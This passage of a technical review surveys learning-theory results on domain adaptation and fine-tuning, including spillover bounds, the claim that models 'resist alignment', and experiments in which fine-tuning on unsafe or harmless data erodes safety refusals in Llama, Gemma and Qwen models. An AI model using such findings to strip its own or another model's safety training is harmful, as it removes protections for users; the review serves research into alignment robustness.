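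When both domains share a best predictor and have equally noisy labels, n source examples are worth about n^(1/ρ) target examples. This formula ignores the complexity of the classifier. Keeping the VC dimension d in Hanneke and Kpotufe's rate changes it to d · (n/d)^(1/ρ), which makes a large difference:

| ρ | Worth of a million source examples | The same with d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
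| 2 | 1,000 | about 32,000 |
| 4 | about 32 | about 5,600 |

By the simple formula, 500 curated examples are worth far more than a million source examples at ρ = 4. In the version that includes d, with d = 1,000, they are worth less than a tenth as much as the million source examples. In both versions, the benefit of extra source data falls quickly as ρ grows. Doubling the worth of the source data takes four times as much of it at ρ = 2 and 16 times as much at ρ = 4.

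The exponent ρ can also be below 1, which makes a source example worth more than a target example. For instance, a classifier meant for noisy field data can learn more from clean laboratory data than from field data. The source and target domains don't have to overlap either. If the classifier is a flat boundary through the origin, and the source and target inputs lie on two spheres of different sizes centered on the origin, then ρ = 1, although the density ratio is undefined and the KL divergence is infinite.

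Under these assumptions, combining the two datasets improves the best guaranteed error by at most a constant factor over training on the more informative one alone. Choosing between the two resulting classifiers by testing them on held-out target examples can be far from optimal, because a small test set is too noisy to show how good the source-trained classifier is. Hanneke and Kpotufe's method instead keeps every classifier whose error on the target data is not clearly worse than the best, then picks the one with the lowest source error.

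A later paper by Hanneke and Kpotufe, *Help Me Help You* (2026), describes cases where combining source and target data works much better than using either alone. Suppose two object recognisers do equally well on the source pictures, but one has learned the objects' shapes and the other their background colours, which are different in the target pictures. A few target examples can rule out the recogniser that depends on backgrounds, and the many source examples can then refine the other. Very few target examples may be enough, because if labels are free of noise, a recogniser that is wrong on a quarter of target pictures gets 17 in a row right less than 1% of the time. The small sample is needed only to select between skills already learned from the source data, as in the superficial alignment hypothesis.

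Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that this advantage never occurs when both the loss and the set of allowed predictors are convex, as in linear regression. They also find that a procedure like fine-tuning, which trains on the source and then on the target, can fail to reach the best possible error when no single predictor is best for both domains.

### When adaptation is impossible

Without any labelled target examples, even reasonable assumptions can fail to guarantee success. A common one is covariate shift, where inputs are distributed differently in the two domains but a given input has the same label in both. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that covariate shift isn't enough, even when combined with either a small divergence or a small best joint error. For every algorithm and any amount of data, there is a labelling of the target that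 satisfies the assumptions but gives the algorithm at least a 50% chance of having an error rate of 50% or more. A small divergence and a small best joint error are sufficient together, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing.

Their constructions use points that alternate along a line, with the source on the odd positions and the target on the even ones. No simple classifier can tell the two sets apart, so the divergence is tiny. Since no point belongs to both sets, the covariate shift assumption holds whatever labels the target points have, and the source labels give no information about the target labels.

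Reweighting can also do harm in this setting. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and all target inputs lie above 0.9. The classifier assigns label 1 below some cut-off and label 0 above it. Training on the unweighted source data puts the cut-off at 0.7, so the classifier labels every target input 0. If the developer reweights the source data to resemble the target, the classifier labels every target input 1. Reweighting therefore removes every error if the true target labels are 1, but makes every answer wrong if they are 0. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so a developer can't use them to tell which case holds, but one labelled target example would be enough.

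A few labels are not always enough. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, consider many small source datasets with noisy labels. All share the target's best classifier, but only some are informative about the target. If nothing indicates which ones are informative, no algorithm can guarantee a better rate than it would get from the target examples alone, because the uninformative datasets can outnumber the informative ones and look like them. If the sources are ranked by closeness to the target, a simple procedure can reach any desired error given enough sources. The theorem does not apply to a single source, where an algorithm can always do nearly as well as if it had known ρ, or to low-noise labels, where pooling all the data is close to optimal.

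The number of labels needed depends on how complicated the shift is. If the target can differ from the source in any way, a few labelled examples generally fail even with unlimited source data, as Ha and Chen (2025) point out in *When few labeled target data suffice*. They then study shifts that change only a few aspects of how the data arise, using models in which the label causes the measurements, as a disease causes symptoms. Source data and unlabelled target data provide most of the structure, so labelled target examples have to supply only the remaining correction. The number of labels needed therefore grows with the dimension of the shift, not the dimension of the data. If the developer does not know which kind of shift has occurred, they can fine-tune from several starting points and choose among the results with a small validation set. This adds a penalty that grows only logarithmically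 with the number of starting points. The proofs cover linear models with squared error.

### Transferring a diffusion model

In *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove a bound for conditional diffusion models, which generate an output, such as a picture, from a condition, such as a written prompt. An encoder turns the condition into a short list of features, and a score network uses them to remove noise. In the text-to-image model that the paper cites, the encoder has 4.7 billion parameters and the score network has between 2 and 8 billion. The theory assumes that the encoder is learned from several source tasks and then frozen, as developers often do during fine-tuning, so the target examples train only a score network.

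The theorem needs four main assumptions:

- Very large values of x are extremely rare.
- The same low-dimensional features contain everything in the condition that matters for x, in every source task and in the target.
- The score changes smoothly with x and with the features.
- The source tasks are diverse enough that an encoder which works for them also works for the target.

Let x have dimension d_x, the condition D and the features d_y. There are K source tasks with n_S examples each, at least as many as the n_T target examples. Apart from logarithms and constants describing the diversity of the tasks, the error is at most about

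n_T^(−1/(d_x + d_y + 9)) + (K·n_S)^(−1/(D + 2))

The error here is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the target distribution assign to the same event. Training on the target examples alone gives an error rate of n_T^(−1/(d_x + D + 9)), where D is the dimension of the whole condition. Transfer uses the source data to learn the encoder, so the rate in n_T depends on the dimension of the condition's features instead of D.

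Pretraining greatly reduces the number of target examples the bound requires, but the number is still impractical. For an output of 10 numbers and a condition of 100 numbers that reduces to 5 features, halving the target term takes 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many target examples. With training from scratch, halving it would take 2¹¹⁹ times as many. For full-size pictures d_x is in the millions, and the bound is useless for a curator with 500 pictures even if they are compressed to a few thousand numbers each. But it is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that 500 pictures are too few.

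Stronger assumptions give much better rates. As Cheng and colleagues report, Yang and colleagues (2024) obtained a target term of n_T^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many examples at any dimension. They assumed that the source and target data are linear transformations of the same hidden variables with the same distribution, so that fine-tuning only has to learn a new linear map. Cheng and colleagues call this assumption stringent. The dependence on dimension may also come partly from the method of proof. *Generative Modeling with Continuous Flows* (2025) proves a sample bound for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, that does not depend exponentially on the dimension of the data, but the bound covers ordinary training and not transfer.

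Pretraining cannot remove all of the target term. *Diffusion Transformers are Provably Optimal In-context Generators* (2026) studies generators that receive n examples of a new task as part of their input. It proves a lower bound on their error that holds for any number of pretraining tasks, even if the designer knows exactly how new tasks arise. If the n examples fit two different tasks equally well, more pretraining cannot determine which one the user wants. The bound applies to the class of tasks as a whole, and particular families within it can be easier or leave no uncertainty.

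### Why larger pretrained models may need fewer examples

In most bounds of this kind, pretraining data and target data contribute separate terms. More pretraining shrinks the pretraining term but doesn't change the rate at which target examples reduce the error. In practice, larger pretrained models often need fewer examples for a new task. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) gives conditions under which this rate improves.

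They split a pretrained model into a feature extractor and a head, and insert a small trainable adapter between them:

prediction = head( adapter( extractor(x) ) )

The motivating example is a model that recognises beds in photographs and must also recognise them in clip art. If the clip art features are a rotated and shifted version of the photograph features, the adapter has to learn only the rotation and shift, while the pretrained parts supply the complicated boundary between beds and everything else. The paper calls this approach caulking, after the filling of gaps in a building.

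The central assumption is that some adapter in a given class can fill the gap almost perfectly. Let b measure the simplicity of that class: with J adjustable parameters, an approximation to any adapter in it has an error of about J^(−b). If the head responds smoothly to its input, the expected squared error after n target examples is at most about

n^(−2b/(2b + 1))

up to constants and logarithms. Ignoring those, the number of examples needed for a squared error of 0.01 is:

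| b | Rate | Target examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | n^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| 1 | n^(−2/3) | 1,000 |
| 2 | n^(−4/5) | about 320 |

If more pretraining data leave a simpler gap to fill, b rises and the required sample shrinks. The theorem assumes this condition, and Fukuchi and colleagues leave open how to design a pretraining method that provably satisfies it, though they found some signs of it in experiments. After pretraining on other kinds of pictures, an image classifier with 68 million parameters adapted best to clip art with a single-layer adapter, while one with 26 million needed a deeper adapter. A test that connected image encoders of two sizes to a small language model gave consistent results. Both experiments varied adapter depth rather than the number of examples, so they support the assumption more than the rate.

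The proofs cover regression and binary classification, but not generation. They also don't cover LoRA, which modifies many layers instead of inserting one adapter. Fukuchi and colleagues suggest that extending the proofs to several adapters would cover LoRA.

### From classifiers to generators

At each step, a language model resembles a classifier that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so results about classifiers apply partly to its individual predictions. They apply less directly to whole texts, because each prediction depends on the tokens the model has already chosen. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of departing from the target, about 39% of 500-token texts will contain at least one departure.

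Fine-tuning also differs from the mixture that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analysed because it ordinarily uses only the target sample, which is the case α = 1 in their bound. The bound doesn't depend on the model's initial weights, so it is the same for a pretrained model and an untrained network. Replay, which mixes general examples into the fine-tuning data, is closer to their setting. Even there, the threshold d/A² gives little guidance, because the VC dimension of a network with billions of weights is also in the billions. When a classifier can separate the two domains perfectly, A is at least 1 and the bound provides no guarantee.

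One of Hanneke and Kpotufe's procedures from 2020 is a better match for fine-tuning. It finds all the predictors that do nearly as well as possible on the source, then chooses the one that does best on the target. It doesn't need the source data after finding these candidates. But it assumes that both domains share a best predictor, whereas a curator who wants to change a model's behaviour usually wants a different answer to the same prompt.

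This assumption can fail badly, as the closing question shows. Suppose that nothing in a prompt indicates whether the answer will end with a question. Always predicting "no question" is wrong for 1% of the base model's answers and 90% of the target's, so the two error rates sum to 0.91. Always predicting "question" is wrong for 99% and 10%, which sum to 1.09. The best joint error for this feature is therefore 0.91, and the base model's data are nearly useless for learning it. The same data remain valuable for grammar, facts and everything else the curator wants to keep. A single divergence or exponent for the whole domain hides this difference between features.

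The limit set by a finite target sample applies to generation, because the lower bound for in-context generators is a theorem about generators. The saving from a shared representation also applies, under the assumptions of Cheng and colleagues. The exchange rate n^(1/ρ) is only an analogy, because it is defined in terms of the excess errors of a fixed class of predictors, not distributions over texts. The theorem about unranked sources is also only an analogy, because a web corpus does not consist of small datasets with one shared best classifier, but it suggests why developers might gain from sorting pretraining data by quality or relevance.

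Ha and Chen prove only for linear models that the number of labels needed depends on the dimension of the shift, but their result also fits the closing-question example. The rate of closing questions is one unknown number, and about 140 examples were enough to estimate it. A doctor's whole manner of answering patients may involve hundreds of unknown numbers, and none of these theorems gives a way to count them.

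## Two theories of what fine-tuning disturbs and what later training undoes

The theorems about sample size cover a model's performance on the target, but not what fine-tuning does to its other outputs. Two newer theories address this. One gives a lower bound on how much fitting a few examples changes the model's outputs on other inputs. The other predicts that a fine-tuned model will return towards its pretraining distribution when training continues.

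### How fitting a few examples changes other outputs

*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines spillover as half the average squared change in a model's output over a set of evaluation inputs. These can be any inputs, such as questions the curator never meant to affect.

Suppose the output f(x) is a single number. Its gradient g(x) lists how fast the output changes with each weight, so changing the weights by a small Δ changes the output by about g(x) · Δ. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights along a linear combination of the gradients at the training examples. The fine-tuning tangent space is the set of all such combinations. With m examples, it has at most m dimensions, while the full weight space has one dimension per weight.

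The tangent-space overlap, γ, measures how strongly movements in this space affect the evaluation outputs. Every movement v of length 1 in the tangent space causes some root-mean-square change in those outputs, and γ is the smallest such change:

γ² = min over v of E[ (g(x) · v)² ]

The theorem gives a lower bound:

spillover ≥ c · ( γ · ‖r‖ / σ )²

Here r is the vector of the model's initial errors on the examples, and ‖r‖ is its length. The number σ is the most that a movement of length 1 can change the outputs on the examples, and c is an unspecified constant.

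The proof starts from the distance the weights must move to correct the errors, which is at least about ‖r‖/σ. Gradient descent keeps this movement inside the tangent space, where any movement changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ times its length. Multiplying the distance by γ and squaring gives the bound.

This argument is exact for a linear model. In a neural network, the gradients change as the weights move, so part of the movement leaves the original tangent space, and the outputs no longer change in proportion to the movement. Awasthi and colleagues show that both errors shrink with the square of ‖r‖, while the main effect shrinks only in proportion to ‖r‖, so the main effect dominates if the requested change is small enough. Earlier theorists had used the fact that the weights barely move to prove that training succeeds. Here, because the weights barely move, their movement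 stays in the directions that also affect other inputs.

For example, in a linear model with two weights, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, the gradient with respect to the weights at any input is the input itself. If the only training example is (1, 0) and the output there is too low by 1, gradient descent raises θ₁ by 1 and leaves θ₂ unchanged. The output at (0.6, 0.8) rises by 0.6, because that input points partly in the same direction as the example, and the output at (0, 1) does not change. If these two inputs make up the evaluation set, γ² is (0.36 + 0)/2 = 0.18, and the spillover is half of that, 0.09.

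### Why small movements are not enough

Developers often try to limit side effects by keeping the weights close to their starting values, with a penalty on movement, a low learning rate or early stopping. In the two-weight example, gradient descent already finds the smallest movement that fits the training point. A penalty on the squared movement, weighted equally with the squared error, halves that movement. The output then rises by 0.5 instead of 1 at the training point and by 0.3 instead of 0.6 at (0.6, 0.8), so the side effect is smaller only because the model has learned less.

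Changing the direction of the movement works better. Suppose the curator adds (0.6, 0.8) as a second training example, with its present output as the desired one. The weights now move by (1, −0.75), which fits both examples. The movement is longer than before, 1.25 instead of 1, but the output at (0.6, 0.8) does not change. However, the output at (0, 1), which did not change in the first version of the training, now falls by 0.75, so extra examples protect the inputs they cover but can shift the damage to others.

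*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* also finds that a model's distance from its starting weights is a poor guide to how well it keeps its general abilities, which varied widely among models that had moved about equally far. Many stabilising methods changed only how fast a model moved along the trade-off between progress on the task and damage elsewhere, not the trade-off itself.

Awasthi and colleagues tested their theory on small models with artificial data. Each input was a sequence of five vectors of 80 numbers. Two populations of inputs, A and B, lay close to two six-dimensional subspaces, which shared anything from none to all six of their directions. The researchers pretrained each model on 5,000 labelled examples from both populations, changed the labels of a few examples from A, fine-tuned on those, and measured how far the outputs on B moved. With 32 fine-tuning examples,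 the average squared changes over 40 trials were:

| Model | No shared directions | All directions shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| One attention layer and a small network | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

Between these extremes, spillover rose with the overlap the researchers computed from the pretrained model's gradients. In a run with 100 examples, penalizing changes to the attention model's weights kept them much closer to their starting values, but spillover remained large wherever the overlap was large.

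When A and B share all their directions, they are the same population, so the right-hand column measures how well the model applies the new labels to fresh inputs of the kind it trained on, which a curator would call learning. The theory does not distinguish this wanted spread from unwanted spread. Fine-tuning succeeds only when the overlap is high with new prompts of the intended kind and low with everything else.

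Another test drew B from a much wider distribution around the same centre as A. Spillover grew as B's inputs moved farther from the training examples, and Awasthi and colleagues conclude that closeness to those examples doesn't explain it. For the linear model, the growth is partly arithmetic, since doubling the length of an input doubles both its output and any change in that output.

### Where the spillover bound stops applying

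The bound becomes less informative as the fine-tuning set grows, because γ is the sensitivity in the least sensitive direction. In the two-weight model, suppose the curator adds (0, 1) to the training set, an example the model already gets right. The weights move as they did with one example, so the spillover is still 0.09. But the tangent space now covers the whole plane, so γ² falls from 0.18 to 0.10 and the bound falls from 0.09 to 0.05. If an added example introduced a direction that did not affect the evaluation outputs, the bound would drop to zero while the actual spillover stayed the same.

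The theorem also requires the fine-tuning set to have far fewer outputs than the model has weights. A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary at each position, so a 500-token answer with a vocabulary of 50,000 has 25 million outputs. About 280 such answers have 7 billion outputs, which matches the number of weights in a typical small language model. Curated sets of a thousand examples are well over this limit, at least if every score counts as a separate output.

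The theorem assumes squared loss, which has an end point where every error is zero, and the proof uses that point to calculate the minimum movement. Language models use log-probability loss, which training can always reduce slightly by making the correct token more probable, so the distance moved depends on when the developer stops training. Awasthi and colleagues offer their result as a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment, but they tested no language models.

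The assumption that gradients barely change matters most when the initial overlap is small. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines why harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests. If safety depended on 1,000 directions among 7 billion, a random update would put only about one seven-millionth of its squared length into them. Springer and colleagues argue that real training can still reach these directions because the curvature of the loss surface bends its path towards them. Under their assumptions, the distance moved into these directions grows at least as t², where t is the training time. The damage to safety grows at least as t⁴, so doubling the training time early on would multiply the lower bound on the damage by 16.

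This is consistent with the spillover theorem, which gives a minimum and does not imply that low overlap is safe. But overlap measured before training may miss much of the eventual change. Springer and colleagues' result is also conditional, because it assumes that the fine-tuning task's curvature is coupled to the sensitive directions and that safety depends on a small set of directions. Judging by its title, *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* disputes that safety has a separate region.

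### Elasticity and data compression

If the evaluation inputs are the prompts of an earlier target sample, the spillover bound also gives a minimum for how much later training disturbs the earlier shift. It doesn't give the direction, so the disturbance could weaken or strengthen the shift. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that the direction is usually back towards pretraining. They call a fine-tuned model elastic if a simple procedure can bring it close to its original distribution with far less data than the fine-tuning used.

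Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p, so a model that predicts a text well can store it in few bits, and lowering the training loss is the same as shortening the code. They represent each dataset as a tree of binary tokens, in which each branch has the probability that a text begins with the corresponding tokens. A finite model captures only the top layers of the tree, and larger models capture more. They treat a model trained on several datasets as one code for the pooled data, so the probability of each branch is the average over the datasets, weighted by their sizes.

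Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, which teach the behaviour the developer wants, and k = |D₁|/|D₂|. By the theorem, adding a little more data, D₃, changes the model's fit to D₂ faster than its fit to D₁, by a factor of order k. For a thousand curated examples and DeepSeek's larger pretraining run, k is about 66 million. If the fit to the pretraining data changed by one billionth of a nat per token, the fit to the curated examples would change by 0.066 nats per token.

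The factor k follows from the pooling alone. Let L₁ and L₂ be the average code lengths per token for the two datasets. The pooled code minimises the total |D₁|·L₁ + |D₂|·L₂, and near a minimum a small adjustment leaves the total almost unchanged:

|D₁| · ΔL₁ + |D₂| · ΔL₂ ≈ 0, so ΔL₂ ≈ −k · ΔL₁

One dataset's total gain equals the other's total loss, and the change per token is k times larger in the small dataset. In their proof, Ji and colleagues assume that the branch probabilities of all the datasets follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few branches hold a large share of the total. They call this assumption the theory's main limitation, but the k-fold ratio doesn't depend on it.

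The theorem as stated in the paper has the normalised compression rates of both datasets rising together, but the minus sign requires them to change in opposite directions. The project page at Peking University has a different version, in which the fit to the pretraining data improves and the fit to the alignment data gets worse. That version assumes that the pretraining data already contain material resembling both the alignment data and the new data. The direction of these changes depends on such assumptions. The fit to the alignment data improves if the new data resemble the alignment data. It also improves slightly if all three datasets are unrelated, as in the paper's version, because the new data dilute the pretraining data that dominate the pool.

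Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in the KL divergence between the model and a dataset corresponds to the stretch. The pretraining data act as a very stiff spring that hardly stretches, so nearly all of the stretch occurs in the alignment data. The analogy matches the relative sizes of the changes but not their directions, since both springs get longer, while the model's fit to one dataset improves as its fit to the other worsens.

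A more serious difficulty is that fine-tuning ordinarily uses only the new data, not the pool. A model that has just been fine-tuned is therefore closer to the minimum for the new data than to the minimum for the pool. Near the minimum for the new data, a small change in the weights hardly affects the fit to those data. The argument for the factor k therefore fails when further training begins, and the case for elasticity rests mainly on experiments.

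### The resistance experiment

Ji and colleagues first tested whether a model moves back along its fine-tuning path more easily than it moves forward. They divided a fine-tuning dataset into thirds, trained a base model on each third in turn, and saved a copy after each. Each copy then answered held-out prompts. The researchers trained a later copy on an earlier copy's answers (backward) and an earlier copy on a later copy's answers (forward), and took a lower training loss to mean easier training.

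They used three of Meta's Llama models and three datasets: Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers; TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; and safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful requests. For Llama2-7B, the losses were:

| Dataset | Copy 2 back to 1 | Copy 1 forward to 2 | Copy 3 back to 1 | Copy 1 forward to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.159 | 0.202 | 0.167 | 0.235 |
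| TruthfulQA | 0.191 | 0.207 | 0.201 | 0.254 |
| BeaverTails | 0.273 | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.288 |

The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons across the three models, by between 0.0002 and 0.096, with a median of 0.016. The comparisons are not independent, because each combination of model and dataset supplies three comparisons among the same three copies.

The losses could differ for reasons unrelated to pretraining, because the two directions use different texts as targets and some texts are easier to predict than others. Suppose copy 1 ends 10% of its answers with a question and copy 2 ends 50% with one. On this feature alone, copy 2 starts with a loss of 0.69 nats on copy 1's answers, and copy 1 starts with a loss of 1.20 nats on copy 2's. Even after perfect training, the losses would be 0.33 and 0.69, because a 10% rate is more predictable than an even split. The backward direction,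 in which copy 2 trains on copy 1's answers, therefore looks easier throughout, although neither copy has any tendency to return. If the rates were swapped, the forward direction would look easier.

For this to explain all 27 results, answers would have to become less predictable as fine-tuning proceeds. This could happen, for instance, if the copies learn to write longer or more varied answers, but the experiment did not measure it. Subtracting each text's own entropy from the loss would partly correct for this. Another useful control would be training both copies on answers from a third model that is equally far from each. The later copy has also had more training, and may have become better at fitting answers of this kind.

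### The rebound experiments

The second set of experiments tested whether models fine-tuned more in one direction revert faster when training reverses. The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Google's Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In one task, the examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews, and a classifier judged the sentiment of reviews the models wrote. In the other, they were safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails, and a separate model scored the safety of the fine-tuned models' answers.

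Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster during the first few negative examples and ended up worse than the others'. The decline then slowed and levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast phase as a rebound towards pretraining and the slow phase as resistance to moving beyond it.

Among Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the pattern was stronger in the larger ones, and a 72-billion-parameter model showed it too. It also grew stronger with more pretraining, in saved versions of TinyLlama from between 0.1 and 3 trillion tokens. On the film reviews, the results were similar when the negative examples came first, as they were when the second stage used a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

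Part of this pattern would appear without any pull towards pretraining. If 100 negative examples close half the gap between a model's score and a shared end point of 50%, a model that starts at 90% loses 20 points and one that starts at 70% loses 10. The model with more positive training falls faster only because it starts farther from the end point. This can't explain why it ends up lower than the other model. But 10,000 favourable reviews also teach a model to write film reviews in general, so it may need fewer unfavourable ones to change the sentiment.

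The trends with model size and pretraining volume are similarly ambiguous. Larger and longer-trained models tend to learn more from each example, so they might respond faster to negative data whatever their history. The size ratio k doesn't include the number of parameters, so it doesn't predict the trend with model size. The trend with pretraining volume fits the theory better, but longer pretraining also produces a more capable model, which could explain the trend instead.

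### Does the model return to its pretraining distribution?

A falling score shows that a behaviour has weakened, but not that the model's whole distribution has returned to where it began. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) distinguishes between the two and repeats the rebound test with newer models, up to 8,192 examples per stage and three random seeds. Models that had learned to give safe answers quickly lost that behaviour when trained on unsafe ones, as did models that had learned to give harmful advice when they were trained on good advice.

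They then measured the log-probability of the safe answers from the first stage in models whose safety score had returned to its original level. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the starting model gave these answers an average of −1.38 nats per token. After 128 steps of safety training and its reversal, the average was −1.15. After 1,024 steps and reversal it was −1.04, which made each token of the old answers about 40% more probable, on average, than in the starting model. All three seeds showed the same pattern, and models with longer first-stage training also relearned the behaviour faster. Reversing a behaviour does not erase the rest of what the model learned with it, though a pull towards pretraining may still exist.

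Huang and colleagues offer a rival account of the rebound. In its simplest form, for a single token and with no interaction between tokens, one training step changes the rate S of desired answers by

ΔS = η · S(1 − S) · [ −S·A + (1 − S)·B + D ]

where η is the learning rate. A is the chance that two desired answers drawn at random are identical, B is the same chance for undesired answers, and D depends on the new training data. The terms with A and B make up the rebound. If 90% of answers are desired and all of those are the same sentence, A is 1 and its term is −0.9. If they are spread evenly over ten sentences, A is 0.1 and the term shrinks to −0.09.

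This formula contains no pretraining data, so a rebound does not by itself show a pull towards pretraining. Variety also matters in this formula, but not in Ji and colleagues' size ratio. To test this, Huang and colleagues built four sets of safe answers to the same harmful requests, ranging from one fixed refusal to answers in ten styles. Among models that started equally safe, those trained on the less varied sets lost their safety faster. However, the division into rebound and new data partly reflects how the terms are grouped. If the new data are the model's own outputs, D exactly cancels the other two terms and nothing changes on average.

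Distances to the original models provide more direct evidence. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two safety-trained assistants on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, a public set of 15,000 instructions with answers. They compared the examples that produced the largest gradients with those near the median, and measured the KL divergence from each resulting model to the pretrained model and to the assistant it had been before:

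| Model | Examples | Divergence to pretrained model | Divergence to original assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Near the median | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Near the median | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on the large-gradient examples left both models closer to pretraining and farther from the assistant, as elasticity predicts. But the strength of this effect varied with the choice of examples, even though the pretraining data were the same in each comparison. The large-gradient examples also pointed somewhat more towards the pretrained weights than the others, but only in parts of the final layer, and the correlations were modest (0.18 to 0.41).

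Bach and colleagues found that the large-gradient examples were mostly questions with short answers, where the assistants would have replied at length. Short answers may resemble pretraining text more than an assistant's replies. If so, training on them would move a model towards its pretraining distribution even if the pretraining data had no lasting influence.

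## Measurements of how little changes in an adapted model

Several groups have measured how much a real adapted model changes, mostly to test the superficial alignment hypothesis. The spillover bound and the theory of elasticity don't give the size of this change.

### The hypothesis and its undefined terms

After fine-tuning a model called LIMA on 1,000 examples, Zhou and colleagues hypothesized in 2023 that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. They proposed that alignment, the later training that turns the model into an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

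In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne and colleagues criticise *LIMA*, which proposed the hypothesis, for not defining "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". Without these definitions, supporters cited different kinds of evidence that a model can be adapted easily, whether with a few examples, changes to a few weights, or a good prompt. Among critics, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) took the hypothesis to mean that performance should stop improving after a little fine-tuning, and found that on many tasks it keeps improving. The original wording is too vague to settle whether this counts against the hypothesis.

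### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the undefined terms with a length. A task consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring answers, and a program's score is its average over those inputs. The complexity of a task T at score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the score:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the same minimum when the program can also use a model's weights θ, which do not count towards its length. The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task. Without a model, a program that solves school maths problems would need its own rules for understanding English, planning the steps and calculating. With a pretrained model, it might only have to load the model and show it an example. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks are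 complex without the pretrained model and simple with it.

The definition sets no threshold for a short program or a good score, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose one. Instead, they plot the best score found at each program length. The lack of a threshold makes their version hard to refute, but the plot lets researchers measure something instead of arguing over words.

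In practice, a program is a Python script plus any data it loads. Neither standard software libraries nor the work of finding the program counts toward its length. A fine-tuning set becomes a program that contains the examples in compressed form, decompresses them, trains the model on them and then answers the test questions. The model itself compresses the examples, with the same code lengths as in Ji and colleagues' theory, so a text with a log-probability of −50 nats takes only 72 bits, however many words it has. An adapter becomes a program that contains the adapter's weights, at 16 bits each, or fewer if training also sets their precision. A prompt becomes a program that stores the compressed prompt and puts it in front of every question.

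### Results for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3

The experiments used the pretrained versions of SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3, with 7 or 32 billion. On their own, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did not do substantially better.

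In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations. The models needed more for instruction following, between one and about three megabytes to reach their best scores on IFEval, a test whose instructions a program can check.

The script takes up most of a very short program. In the 4,358-bit program, the script that handles the prompt takes 3,704 bits, which leaves about 650 bits, or 82 bytes, for the compressed prompt. Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, training on part of the data scored best at medium lengths, and adapters scored best among the longest.

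All of these lengths are upper bounds, because no algorithm can compute task complexity and researchers can only report the shortest program they have found. The bounds can be very loose. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best maths score only with a program of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes), about the size of all its weights, while the compressed training data take up only about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that contained the data and repeated the training exactly should produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long. Nobody has measured the complexity of these tasks without a model, so the claim that they are complex to begin with is based on intuition.

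The best program found for an Olmo 3 network with 7 billion random weights scored 1.1% in maths, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained network. Pretraining therefore makes good scores reachable, but often only with long programs. The pretrained network's best maths score required a program of 5 million bits, and its best instruction-following score required 25 million. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores.

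Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. However, the post-training data included the training sets for both tests, which could explain part of the effect. A short program for a post-trained model also doesn't mean that post-training changed little, because the measure doesn't count the weights, which hold what the model learned from billions of post-training tokens. With the best program tried on each version, SmolLM3 scored 58.4% in maths before post-training and 82.8% after.

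### Comparing two models token by token

A more direct measurement is to give both models the same text and compare their predictions at every position. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the pretrained version the query and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat version's next token. That token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly matters of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Factual words, such as the name of a dog breed, mostly matched.

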